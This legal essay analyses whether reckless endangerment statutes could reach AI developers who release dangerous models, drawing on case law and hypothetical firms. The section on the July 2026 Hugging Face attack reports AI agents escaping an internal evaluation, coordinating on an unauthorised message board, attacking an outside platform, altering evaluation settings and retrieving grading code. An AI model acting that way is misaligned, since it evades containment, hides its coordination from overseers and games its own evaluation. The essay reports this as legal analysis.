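# Reckless endangerment and the release of dangerous AI models before anyone is hurt

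## What is a reckless endangerment offence?

Reckless endangerment is the crime of consciously exposing other people to a danger of death or serious injury. The crime is complete once the danger exists, whether or not anyone is harmed. Other endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, share this feature. In a typical American case, someone fires a gun in a residential street. No court seems to have decided whether a company could commit this crime by releasing a dangerous AI model that has not yet hurt anyone.

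The best-known wording of the offence is in the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft criminal code from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and law professors. The institute adopted the Code in 1962 and later republished it with official notes. The Code is not law, but state legislatures borrow from it. Herbert Wechsler, the institute's director, counted thirty-four state enactments between 1962 and 1983 that show its influence.

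Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each build a chatbot that answers medical questions. Each company's own tests show that its model occasionally recommends a fatal combination of drugs. The managers of both companies read the results and release the models anyway. Three of Alder's users follow the advice and die. None of Birch's users happens to ask a question that triggers the fault before Birch fixes it.

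Manslaughter is a result crime, meaning that it requires a harm to have occurred. Under the Code a reckless killing is manslaughter, a felony of the second degree. To convict Alder of it, a prosecutor would have to prove that the users would have lived but for the release, and that their deaths fell within, or close enough to, the risk the managers knew about. The prosecutor could not charge Birch with homicide, however bad its managers' conduct, because nobody died. An endangerment offence could cover both companies, because it depends on the danger at the time of release, which was the same for both. It would also help the prosecutor against Alder. The Code allows a jury to convict a defendant of a lesser offence that differs from the one charged only in requiring a less serious injury or just a risk of injury, so jurors who doubted that the chatbot caused the deaths could still find that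 it endangered the users.

### The wording of section 211.2

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code defines the offence in one sentence and adds a presumption about guns. Anyone who "recklessly engages in conduct which places or may place another person in danger of ..." commits a misdemeanour. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, uses the same words.

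Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code does not limit the kind of conduct it covers, and its explanatory note says it deals with endangerment "by any means". Publishing a model is plainly an act, but leaving a faulty model online or failing to monitor how people use it is harder to classify. If a court treats either as an omission, the Code allows liability only where the definition of the offence or some other law creates a duty to act, and section 211.2 creates no such duty. A prosecutor would therefore do better to base the case on the decision to release the model than on what the company failed to do afterwards.

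The phrase "places or may place" covers more than conduct that actually puts someone in danger. A man who fires through the wall of a house while a family is eating dinner inside places them in danger. If the family turns out to be away, he arguably does not, but his shot is still of a kind that may place someone in danger. The words "or may place" could matter a good deal for software, since nobody knows on release day who will use a model or for what. State statutes differ on this point, and Hawaii's legislature left those words out.

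The danger must threaten "another person", so someone who plays Russian roulette alone in a locked room does not commit the crime. The text does not require the prosecutor to name the person endangered.

The danger must also be one of death or serious bodily injury. The Code defines serious bodily injury as injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes serious permanent disfigurement or long-lasting loss of the use of a body part. The crime does not cover the theft of data or money, however large the loss. A model's skill at breaking into computers would matter under section 211.2 only if the break-ins could kill or seriously injure someone, for example by shutting down hospital equipment.

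The remaining element is recklessness, which the Code defines in section 2.02(2)(c). A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The defendant must therefore be aware of the risk. The managers of Alder and Birch were aware of it because they had read the test results. Managers who never ran the tests might be negligent, which under the Code means failing to notice a risk they should have noticed, but they would not be reckless, and section 211.2 would not apply to them.

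The other part is a judgment about the conduct. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knowingly takes a large risk with the patient's life, but is not reckless, because the purpose justifies the risk. Birch would presumably argue that its chatbot's risk is justified too, because it gives sound advice to many people who cannot get to a doctor and only rarely gives a bad answer. A jury would have to weigh that benefit against the danger, taking into account what the managers knew and how cheaply they could have fixed the fault beforehand.

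### Why the drafters wrote one general crime

Before the Code, American legislatures dealt with dangerous conduct one danger at a time. The institute's note mentions statutes on reckless driving and on the reckless use of firearms. The official commentary printed with the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reckless endangering in the second degree* lists separate provisions in Hawaii's old law on spreading dangerous disease, storing explosives in populated areas, blasting with too large a charge, letting dangerous animals loose and scattering poison. The commentators observed that all of these involved the reckless endangering of human life, and that a single general crime removes the need for "special legislation on each dangerous instrument or act".

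Guam made the same change. The official comment in Guam Code Annotated's *Reckless Conduct; Defined and Punished* describes the older provisions as aimed at conduct that endangered life but "fortuitously" injured nobody.

This history gives a prosecutor the best textual reason to think that the offence could cover AI. A list of forbidden instruments goes out of date when somebody invents a new one, so the drafters chose general wording that would spare legislators from having to foresee every danger. Their failure to foresee language models is therefore a weak reason to exclude them. But because section 211.2 is so broad, an AI developer has to guess what a jury will consider reckless, whereas a quarry owner can learn what to do from a statute against overcharged blasting.

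The Code's drafters set a low penalty for endangerment, making it a misdemeanour that prosecutors must charge within two years, while manslaughter is a felony with a three-year limit. In Vermont, the maximum is one year in prison, a fine of $1,000, or both, according to FindLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*. The law professor Moriarty wrote in *Dumb and Dumber* (2010) that about sixty per cent of states have the offence, usually with a maximum of around a year. He thought this too little for cases in which one person's recklessness helps another to kill, but his objection has less force where nobody has died. Some states also have an aggravated form of the offence. In Hawaii, endangerment becomes a felony when the means are capable of causing widespread damage, which might describe some frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time).

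### Attempt, negligence and regulatory breach

Attempt also needs no victim, but Birch lacked the state of mind it requires. To convict someone of attempting a crime defined by its result, the prosecutor must show under section 5.01 of the Code that the defendant acted with the purpose of causing that result or believed that it would follow. Birch's managers hoped that no user would die and thought it likely that none would. Moriarty quotes a Colorado court as saying that the words attempt and negligence "are at war with one another". The same problem applies to recklessness, because a person cannot try to cause something that they are merely willing to risk. Because attempt requires purpose or belief, the Code punishes it far more heavily than reckless endangerment, and attempted murder is a felony of the second degree.

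In civil negligence, an injured person can sue a careless company without proving that anyone there was aware of the risk, which makes the claim easier than a prosecution for endangerment. But the claimant must have suffered damage. The families of Alder's users could therefore sue Alder, while Birch's users, who got sensible answers and suffered no damage, have no claim in negligence.

A company breaks a regulatory rule by not doing what the rule requires, such as filing a safety report or paying for an audit. The regulator need not show that the lapse put anyone at risk, and often need not show a guilty mind either. Because strict-liability offences require no guilty mind, the Code's drafters wanted most of them to count as mere "violations", which carry a fine and no criminal record. If Birch files a perfect report and then releases its chatbot, it has complied with the reporting rule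 but may still have committed reckless endangerment. If it files late and the chatbot is harmless, it has broken the reporting rule but has not committed reckless endangerment.

### Concrete and abstract danger

Legislators who want to punish danger can leave the court to decide whether it existed. The prosecution must then prove a danger in the particular case, known as a concrete danger. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend as another car approaches creates a concrete danger, and the other driver can testify to it. Legislators can instead decide in advance that a whole type of conduct is dangerous, which lawyers call abstract danger. A motorist over the alcohol limit, for example, commits an offence even if the road is empty.

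Section 211.2 mostly follows the concrete model. The words "may place" loosen it, but the prosecutor must still show that this conduct could have endangered someone. The presumption about guns, which has no equivalent for software, loosens it a little further. If a person knowingly points a firearm at somebody, the Code presumes both recklessness and danger, even if the person thought the gun was empty. Under the Code's general rules, a jury may treat the pointing as sufficient evidence, but it must still be sure of the danger beyond reasonable doubt on all the evidence.

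When the science is unsettled, the outcome of an AI prosecution depends on whether the offence requires concrete danger. If experts disagree about whether a model gives real help to someone making a poison, a prosecutor who must prove concrete danger will probably lose. A legislature could avoid that dispute by banning the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of chemical knowledge, but the ban would also punish developers whose models threatened nobody. Italy's new AI offence, Article 437-bis of its Criminal Code, requires concrete danger.

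### How a model reaches the world

Developers release models in two main ways. One is a hosted service, such as ChatGPT, where the company runs the model on its own computers and users send it requests over the internet. The company can record what people ask, block certain answers, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model within hours, but it cannot take back an answer that a user has already copied.

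A company that releases open weights lets anyone download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. People can then run the model on their own machines and modify it, including by training it to drop the refusals the developer built in. The developer can replace the file with a better one, but the old copies still work, and in practice nobody can recall them.

Companies also use models internally, for research or to write their own software. This is not a release, since nobody outside the company receives the model, and the developer is nominally in full control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a November 2026 suit against OpenAI, alleges that such control failed in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked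 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had allegedly left off the safeguards it puts on its public models, and by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Since section 211.2 covers any conduct, internal testing that put lives at risk could in principle qualify too.

The control a developer keeps after release affects how large the risk was at the time of release. Birch, with a hosted chatbot, could plan to read the first week's conversations and shut the service down at the first lethal answer, and a jury might think that this plan made the risk smaller or easier to justify. A developer that publishes weights can't make such a plan. But withdrawing a model later does not undo the crime. The Code gives a defence to people who voluntarily abandon an attempt before it succeeds, but section 211.2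 has no equivalent for a company that endangers its users and then withdraws the model.

### Has anyone been prosecuted?

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor anywhere appears to have charged an AI developer over a release that hurt nobody.

The closest thing to a reckless endangerment case over the release of an AI model is a criminal investigation in Florida, though in that case people had already been hurt. The investigation was announced in April 2026, according to Legal Daily's *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. It follows a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people and injured six. The suspect had asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate civil case against OpenAI on 1 June. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, described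 a further step in that case in late September.

Cases that rest on danger more than on injury have so far been civil. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on the law of nuisance and unfair competition. The same month, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction. Their pleading, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), comes close to alleging recklessness. It argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and it quotes their chief executives on the chance of catastrophe, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. A prosecutor could use such remarks, but they would not be enough alone, because a view about where the technology is heading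 does not show knowledge that a particular model could kill someone on the day of its release. Alder's and Birch's test results would be far stronger evidence.

Prosecutors have lately preferred persuasion. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

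## When does releasing a model put someone in danger?

A prosecutor who wanted to charge Birch would start with the local statute, because some legislatures that borrowed section 211.2 changed its description of the danger. These small changes in wording could make the same release a crime in Pittsburgh and lawful in Nashville.

### The wording in different states

Pennsylvania kept the Code's phrase "places or may place", but Wyoming dropped "or may place". Wyoming Statutes' *Reckless endangering; penalty* covers only conduct that "places another person in danger", and Hawaii's misdemeanour is similar. On this wording, a Wyoming prosecutor must show that somebody was in danger, while a Pennsylvania prosecutor can point to somebody who might have been.

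Other legislatures used the word "risk" instead of "danger". New York Penal Law's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* covers conduct that creates "a substantial risk of serious physical injury", and Colorado Statutes' *Reckless endangerment* is almost identical. Washington's statute requires a substantial risk of death or serious physical injury. The word "substantial" gives a jury some idea of how large the risk must be, though none of these statutes gives a number.

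In Tennessee, Texas and Arizona, the harm must also be close in time. Tennessee Code Annotated's *Reckless endangerment* keeps the phrase "places or may place" but requires "imminent danger". Texas requires imminent danger of serious bodily injury. Arizona Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* requires a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, and makes the offence a felony if the risk is of death.

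North Dakota's legislature, by contrast, defined risk most broadly. Under the state's *Reckless endangerment* statute, there is a risk "if the potential for harm exists", even if nobody was actually in danger.

On the morning of its release, Birch's chatbot has the fault, but nobody has yet asked it about the two drugs. The release easily fits Pennsylvania's wording because it may place a user in danger. In Wyoming, the prosecutor would want evidence that some users were taking the drugs or about to take them. In New York and Colorado, the lawyers would argue about how often the fault appears and how many people use the service. In Texas, the defence would say that a danger is not imminent while it depends on a question nobody has asked. The prosecutor would reply that, with enough users, somebody could ask it within the hour.

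New York also has a felony version, reckless endangerment in the first degree, which a person commits by recklessly creating "a grave risk of death to another person" in circumstances that show a depraved indifference to human life. Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I*, a set of teaching materials, lists it as a class D felony, one grade below reckless manslaughter. Under *People v. Ostraticky*, which reduced a first-degree conviction to the second degree, the felony requires extreme conduct and a grave risk of death, while the misdemeanour requires only a substantial risk of a lesser injury.

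Depraved indifference would be the hardest part to prove against a company. New York's courts used to judge it by how bad the circumstances looked. Since the 2006 decision in *People v Feingold*, they have treated it as a state of mind, roughly not caring whether others live or die. The model jury instruction in New York Courts' *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* follows that decision. The state's highest court has applied this standard strictly. New York Appellate Digest's *Reckless Endangerment* describes a defendant who had unprotected sex with a partner after learning that he had HIV. The court found no depraved indifference, even though the partner later tested positive. A company that tested its model, wrote a safety report and fitted filters that turned out to be weak could show a jury that it cared somewhat.

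### Actual danger and apparent danger

Courts have decided cases in which everyone believed in a danger that did not exist. Most involve guns that could not fire.

Mary Trowbridge pointed an empty BB gun at two police officers after an argument, and they took cover and drew their own guns. In *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed her conviction. It held that the prosecution must prove danger, not merely the fear of it, so the defendant must have had an actual present ability to do harm. The court added that Pennsylvania's legislature had copied the first sentence of section 211.2 but left out the presumption about pointing firearms.

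New York's highest court reached the same result in 1988 on harder facts. According to Lexplug's summary of *People v. Davis*, a robber running from the police turned, aimed a pistol at their patrol car and pulled the trigger. The pistol didn't fire because it had gone off a few minutes earlier and the spent cartridge case had jammed in the chamber. The majority held that a gun that could not fire created no grave risk of death. A person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible to complete, because attempt depends on intent, but reckless endangerment depends on the risk the conduct actually created.

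Three of the seven judges in *People v. Davis* disagreed. Judge Bellacosa wrote for them that the majority had considered only a single moment, and that another squeeze of the trigger or a knock from the palm of a hand could have cleared the jam and killed an officer.

North Dakota's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the same year, mainly because the state's statute is unusual. Vande Walle (1988), in *State v. Meier*, upheld the conviction of a man who had pointed an empty rifle at a sheriff and a deputy, because the rifle could have been loaded. The opinion quotes the Code's official commentary, under which firing at an occupied building may be enough even if all the residents are out. It also rejects the inference that the Pennsylvania court drew from the missing presumption. One judge dissented and thought it essential to know whether the gun was loaded.

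A model that alarms its testers but could not help anyone to kill is like an empty gun. Suppose Birch's managers believed a report that their chatbot could design a lethal virus and released it anyway, but the report was wrong and none of the designs would have worked. The release would probably not be a crime in Pennsylvania or New York, but it might be in North Dakota. A chatbot that does recommend fatal drug combinations is more like a loaded gun, even if no user is ever harmed. The Pennsylvania court had already accepted, in *Commonwealth v. Goosby*, that a defendant who pulled the trigger on a live cartridge could be guilty even though it misfired.

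A hosted model with dangerous knowledge, behind a filter that has so far blocked every dangerous request, is rather like the jammed pistol in *Davis*. The developer would cite the majority. The prosecutor would borrow Bellacosa's answer that the jam could have been cleared, and argue that a reworded request could have got past the filter. This leaves aside whether it matters that a user has to do the rewording. The prosecutor's answer is stronger here than in *Davis*, because a filter may face millions of requests, while the robber had time for perhaps one more shot. It is stronger still with open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

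### Does somebody have to be there?

A loaded gun pointed at an empty field endangers nobody. Holder (1999) dealt with this problem for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *State of Tennessee v. Robert A. Payne*, a case about two car chases through the same Nashville neighbourhood. In the first, Payne drove at 70 to 80 miles an hour through residential streets soon after midnight, with one police officer behind him. Four days later he fled from the police past people on the pavements and other drivers, hit a car and killed a five-year-old girl. The jury convicted him of vehicular homicide and assault, and found that he had recklessly endangered the public at large in both chases.

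The court upheld the endangerment conviction for the later chase but set aside the one for the earlier chase because the state had not shown that anyone except the officer was there. Holder defined a "zone of danger" as the area where there is a reasonable probability that the defendant's conduct would put anyone present in imminent danger. Prosecutors need not name the people in the zone, but they must prove that somebody was in it. Holder based this requirement on the word "imminent" and distinguished the Code, which does not contain that word.

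New York courts have required a similar presence without that word. New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence Insufficient to Support Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* reports that a court reversed a conviction for firing up to five shots from a street corner because the prosecution had no evidence that anyone was near the line of fire. In New York Courts' *People v Payne*, an unrelated case of 2010, however, the court held that the defendant need not have been close to the victims. This helps a prosecutor when the defendant is a company in San Francisco and the victims could be anywhere.

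Colorado's courts may be stricter. In *People v. Griego* (Gabriel, 2018), police had twice caught a man drunk in his car. On one night he had swerved over the centre line while the only oncoming driver pulled over at least 100 feet away, and on another he was asleep at the wheel with nobody nearby. Prosecutors charged him with attempted manslaughter and attempted assault of "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". The state's Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show a risk to a discernible person, not just to the public at large. Otherwise, it reasoned, they could turn almost every drunk-driving case into a felony. Two judges dissented. The decision concerns attempts, but Colorado's endangerment statute also requires a risk to "another person", so a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

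Victims can still count even if nobody could have named them on release day. A man who puts a poisoned bottle back on a supermarket shelf does not know who will buy it, and it would be odd if that were a defense. The prosecutor needs evidence that somebody would come within reach of the danger. In Birch's case, those people are fairly clearly the ones who use the chatbot and take one of the two drugs. The company's records might show how many such people there were, which is roughly the evidence the state lacked for Payne's first chase.

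The zone-of-danger test is harder to apply to a model that might one day help a terrorist. Under Holder, the zone is an area where harm is reasonably probable for whoever is there. A prosecutor could enlarge the zone to a whole country or the world, but each person's probability of harm would then be tiny.

The delay between release and harm also matters. Somebody who downloads open weights today may not misuse them for two years, and could then hurt a child who was not born when the developer published them. The opinion in *Meier* quotes a comment by the drafters of a proposed federal code that the offence deals with "prospective risks", which would fit such a case. The imminence requirement in Tennessee, Texas and Arizona would probably exclude it. For states with neither wording, the cases about guns and cars give little guidance, because a bullet does its damage within seconds.

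### Robinson's criticism of the Code

The Code does not define danger, so the courts have had to work out what it means. Robinson (2003), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, regards this as a basic flaw in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*. He argues that a criminal code must set out both what people may not do, so that they know in advance, and how courts should judge them afterwards. The Code's long definition of recklessness helps a jury decide whether a defendant deserves blame for ignoring a risk, but it does not specify which risks the law forbids.

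One of Robinson's examples is a driver who passes a school at 50 miles an hour, believing that the children are playing outside, when they are in fact indoors and nobody is in danger. Robinson reads the Code as making this driver guilty of reckless endangerment, partly because the risk is judged by the circumstances as the driver understood them and partly because of the words "or may place". Another driver, who passes at the same speed when the children are outside but never thinks about them, is not guilty even though he has endangered them.

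The same reasoning gives strange results for AI companies. A company would be guilty if it released a harmless model that a faulty test had labelled lethal, but not if it released a lethal model without testing it. *Trowbridge* and *Davis* would protect the company that released the harmless model in the states where they were decided.

Robinson would add a definition of a prohibited risk, based on what a reasonable person would accept given the likelihood of the harm, its seriousness and the circumstances. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant actually created such a risk. Without such a risk, the crime would be at most attempted endangerment, with a lower penalty. He also suggests that legislators might consider an offence of negligent endangerment, which could cover the company that never ran the tests. He accepts, though, that they might reasonably decide such conduct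 is too minor for the criminal law.

His longer draft has an exception for risky conduct that is common and that the community generally thinks lawful. A developer could try to use it, since companies often release new models and few people think of this as a crime. The outcome would depend largely on how the court described the conduct, because releasing a model is common but releasing one after the company's own tests have shown that it can kill people presumably is not.

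Robinson describes a sliding scale of risk. The less likely the harm, the worse it must be before the law forbids the conduct, and the conduct's benefits count as well. The Colorado Supreme Court took a similar approach to recklessness in *People v. Hall* (2000). Nathan Hall, a trained ski racer, sped out of control down a slope at Vail and killed another skier. The county court dismissed the manslaughter charge. The district court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not, and that skiing too fast does not usually kill anyone. The Supreme Court sent Hall for trial, holding that a court must weigh the likelihood of the harm against its magnitude. It did so even though a detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on that mountain, so the rarity of a type of accident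 does not by itself defeat the charge.

### One release counted in different ways

Suppose a third company, Cedar, publishes the weights of a frontier model in a country of 300 million people. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the model will enable an attack, and the attack would kill 10,000 people. Otherwise nobody dies. Cedar's managers know these figures, and we will assume for now that the jury accepts them.

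If releasing a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills no one, the expected number of deaths is 5. Spread over a population of 300 million, that gives each person a 1 in 60 million risk of dying. The prosecutor would emphasise the five expected deaths, while the defence would emphasise the risk to each person and point out that an American's chance of dying on the roads in any one year is thousands of times higher.

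Cedar would also say that much of this danger already existed, because an attacker could have used an older model or a rival's. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what existed without it. If 80 per cent of the risk existed anyway, Cedar's release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack and one expected death, or a risk of 1 in 300 million for each person.

| Danger element | States | Count that best fits the words | Likely verdict on the total risk | Likely verdict on the marginal risk |
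|---|---|---|---|---|
| "places or may place" | Pennsylvania | Chance that anyone dies | Conviction possible at 1 in 2,000 | Conviction less likely at 1 in 10,000 |
| "places" | Wyoming, Hawaii | Risk to a particular person | Acquittal at 1 in 60 million | Acquittal at 1 in 300 million |
| "substantial risk" | New York, Colorado, Washington | Chance that anyone dies or suffers serious injury | Uncertain at 1 in 2,000 | Acquittal likely at 1 in 10,000 |
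| "imminent" | Texas, Tennessee, Arizona | Chance of harm in the near future | Acquittal, at some fraction of 1 in 2,000 | Acquittal, at some fraction of 1 in 10,000 |

These verdicts are guesses, since no court has had to choose between the counts. The prosecutor has the best chance in Pennsylvania, where the words "may place" should make it enough that somebody, somewhere, might die. The jury would still have to find the risk substantial and unjustifiable. In *Com. v. Rivera*, the Pennsylvania Superior Court described the offence as aimed at serious risks out of proportion to any utility the conduct might have, so Cedar could tell the jury about the useful things people do with its model.

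In Wyoming, the defence would ask the prosecutor to identify one person whom the release had placed in danger, and few people would call a 1 in 60 million chance a danger. The prosecutor might answer that the population as a whole faced a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 10,000 people. That argument would be easier to make in Tennessee, where the code defines "person" to include the plural, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

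None of these statutes mentions expected deaths. The number of expected deaths can affect the verdict only if a court follows *Hall* and lets the jury consider how terrible the attack would be when deciding whether the risk was "substantial". Hawaii's felony statute comes closest to taking the number of victims into account. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Reckless endangering in the first degree* applies to a defendant who uses "widely dangerous means", and the official commentary justifies the heavier penalty by comparing this with conduct that threatens only one person or a few. But the defendant must still have placed another person in danger, so the 1 in 60 million figure matters here too.

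The marginal figures seem to be the right ones in principle. *Trowbridge* treats causation as a separate element, so the danger must come from the defendant's conduct, and Robinson measures the speeding driver's risk against the risk at 30 miles an hour. But if Alder and Cedar publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that the other's release would have created the danger anyway, and both go free. A court might avoid this by subtracting only the risk from models that were already public, but then whoever publishes first takes most of the blame.

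Birch is an easier case for the law. Suppose its fault appears in one medical conversation in a million, users have a million such conversations before the fix, and half of those who get the fatal advice would follow it. The expected number of deaths is 0.5, a tenth of Cedar's. But the chance that at least one person dies is about 39 per cent, nearly 800 times Cedar's. Because juries look for a likely victim, a prosecutor would much rather bring a case over Birch than over Cedar, even though Cedar's release is more dangerous by expected deaths.

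### Proving danger without an injury

A jury in a real trial would not have a figure like 1 in 2,000, so the prosecution would have to prove the danger from other evidence. The law does not require an injury, as the New York decision in *People v. Conyers* confirms, but in practice the danger is harder to prove when nobody has been hurt. Robinson cites research showing that people overestimate a risk once the harm has happened, and a jury might well underestimate a risk that caused no harm.

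A Tennessee case shows how a prosecution for reckless endangerment can fail. According to an opinion published by the Tennessee Courts, witnesses saw the defendant fire a pistol into the air in a crowded area. The judge thought this was reckless but found for the defendant, because the state had not shown whether a falling bullet lands hard enough to kill anyone and the judge would not guess.

Capability evaluations could supply the missing scientific evidence for an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published one on 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without help in every run they completed, although the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.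 An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

This is good evidence that the new models have a dangerous capability. It comes from an outside body, the result was consistent, and almost any criminal could afford the cost. The earlier model's failure is also evidence of marginal risk, because it suggests that the new models can do something their predecessor could not.

But the institute tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have, on a network that nobody was defending, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A prosecutor would also have to show that the same skill works against, say, a hospital's systems, and that patients would die as a result.

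For a release to lead to a death, somebody has to attempt an attack, get past the safeguards and beat the defenders, and the damage has to be lethal. If each of these four steps had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be 1 in 10,000. If an evaluation proved that the model always beats the defenders, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the jury would still have to estimate the chances of the other three steps. A better test for a court would run the released version, with its safeguards, against a defended copy of a hospital network and compare the results with what attackers can do using older models.

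A test that an institute publishes after the release can help prove that the model was dangerous all along, but it cannot prove that the managers knew this when they released it.

### Was anyone in danger in the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, not a release, but it is a useful case because so much is known about it. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. By OpenAI's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers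 on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

This was a serious failure of control, but it probably didn't put anyone in danger of death or serious injury, since none of these accounts describes a threat to life. On the known facts, a charge would fail in Wyoming, New York or Tennessee, and very likely in Pennsylvania too.

A prosecutor would have to base the case on what the agents could have done. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, skilled at hacking, were on the internet, allegedly for more than two days without OpenAI noticing, and they could have attacked a hospital. That is at least a respectable argument in North Dakota, where the potential for harm is enough. But it would need evidence that the agents had some reason to target a hospital, and their apparent focus on the scoring suggests they had none. The prosecutor would also have to show that OpenAI's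 managers knew beforehand that the agents might escape, which would be easier to prove if it happened again.

The *Los Angeles Times*, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reports that the company called the break-in a "warning shot". In Tennessee, a literal warning shot may not be reckless endangerment. An opinion on the Tennessee Courts website quotes *State v. Fox*, which held that firing a gun into the air is reckless endangerment only if it creates an imminent risk to some person or class of persons.

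### Bad bridges and the necessity defence

Some people who think existing law could already apply to frontier AI compare its development to shoddy work on a safety-critical system, such as a bridge built with substandard materials. The comparison fits Birch, which knew of a particular defect and had a fair idea of how many people would be exposed to it.

The comparison with a bridge built from bad steel is weaker as an argument that frontier development as a whole endangers everybody. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge should carry and how far the bad steel falls short. AI developers have no agreed way to make such a calculation for a model, and when the leading companies all work in much the same way, it is difficult to prove that one of them departed grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. A whole industry can be reckless, but the prosecutor would have to explain what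 it should have done differently.

Supporters of the comparison also mention deaths that chatbots have contributed to, including suicides. These deaths show that a chatbot can endanger a vulnerable user, but they are little evidence that a more capable model would escape its developer's control and kill people. That is a different danger and needs its own proof. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant to it, because the attack shows that a leading developer can lose track of its agents for days.

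Members of Stop AI, a group that uses non-violent obstruction, faced jail over their actions against OpenAI and planned to plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a lesser crime to prevent something worse. California allows this defence only in an emergency, so the protesters had to argue that the harm from AI was close at hand. A prosecutor in Texas or Tennessee would have to prove much the same thing against a developer.

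The protesters have less to prove than a prosecutor would. In California a defendant has to establish necessity only on the balance of probabilities, and a reasonable belief in the emergency is enough. A prosecutor has to prove a real danger beyond reasonable doubt. So an acquittal on this ground would not show that OpenAI had endangered anyone, and a jury's verdict would not bind another court. If a judge ruled that the harm was too remote for the defence, developers in Texas and Tennessee could cite the ruling as a persuasive argument. It would help a developer in Pennsylvania less, because the danger there does not have to be imminent.

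## Does the danger count if a user has to misuse the model first?

Birch's users come to harm by trusting its chatbot, but for the attack that Cedar's weights might enable, somebody has to decide to kill people and use the model to do it. Many of the disasters people fear from frontier models also require someone to misuse the model deliberately. Cedar would say that the danger comes from the attacker and that it only published a file.

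### Intervening acts

A prosecutor who charges a result crime has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Another person's later act, which lawyers call an intervening act, can break the chain of causation. The usual example is a free and informed choice. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs a neighbour to death with it, the customer is to blame for the death, because the law treats adults as responsible for what they choose to do.

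English courts apply this idea strictly. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Breaking the chain*, the judges treated informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings" who can make their own decisions. Scotland's High Court rejected the same argument two years later in *MacAngus v HM Advocate*. The prosecution there must still prove that the supply was reckless, according to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, *(1) Kevin MacAngus (2) Michael Kane v HM Advocate* (2009).

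American courts tend to ask whether the later act was foreseeable. In *Christina Granados McCauley v. State of Maryland* (Nazarian, 2020), a dealer sold carfentanil, an animal tranquilliser roughly 100 times as strong as fentanyl, and one of her customers died. The dealer argued that the customer's own decision to take the drug had broken the chain of causation, but the court thought it entirely foreseeable that a customer would take the drug she had bought.

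Prosecutors charging reckless endangerment don't have to trace an injury back to the defendant, so there is no causal chain for a user's misuse to break. New York's highest court drew this distinction in *People v. Roth* (1992), after an explosion killed an employee of a petroleum transport company. According to the dissent in *People v Li* (Fahey, 2019), the court upheld the dismissal of the homicide charges against the company and two managers because prosecutors had to show that the explosion was foreseeable in the way it actually happened. It reinstated the endangerment charge, which requires no injury.

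The user's choice still matters because it affects how large the danger is. If the model can cause harm only when someone misuses it, the risk of harm can be no greater than the chance of misuse. The jury therefore has to estimate how likely the misuse was, which is a question of fact. A developer can lose on that question even if the misuser would deserve most of the blame.

The Maryland case *Minor v. State* is an extreme test of whether a danger counts when the harm depends on another person's choice. Nelson Minor and his brother Kenneth had been drinking all day and talking about Russian roulette. Nelson handed Kenneth a loaded shotgun with the safety off and dared him to go first. Kenneth shot himself. Nelson had expected him to put the safety on and give the gun back, and he argued that the death was Kenneth's own free act. The intermediate appeal court rejected this argument because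 Kenneth had just told his brother that he would do it (Bishop, 1991). The state's highest court upheld the conviction, holding that the statute punishes the reckless conduct and not the harm (Murphy, 1992).

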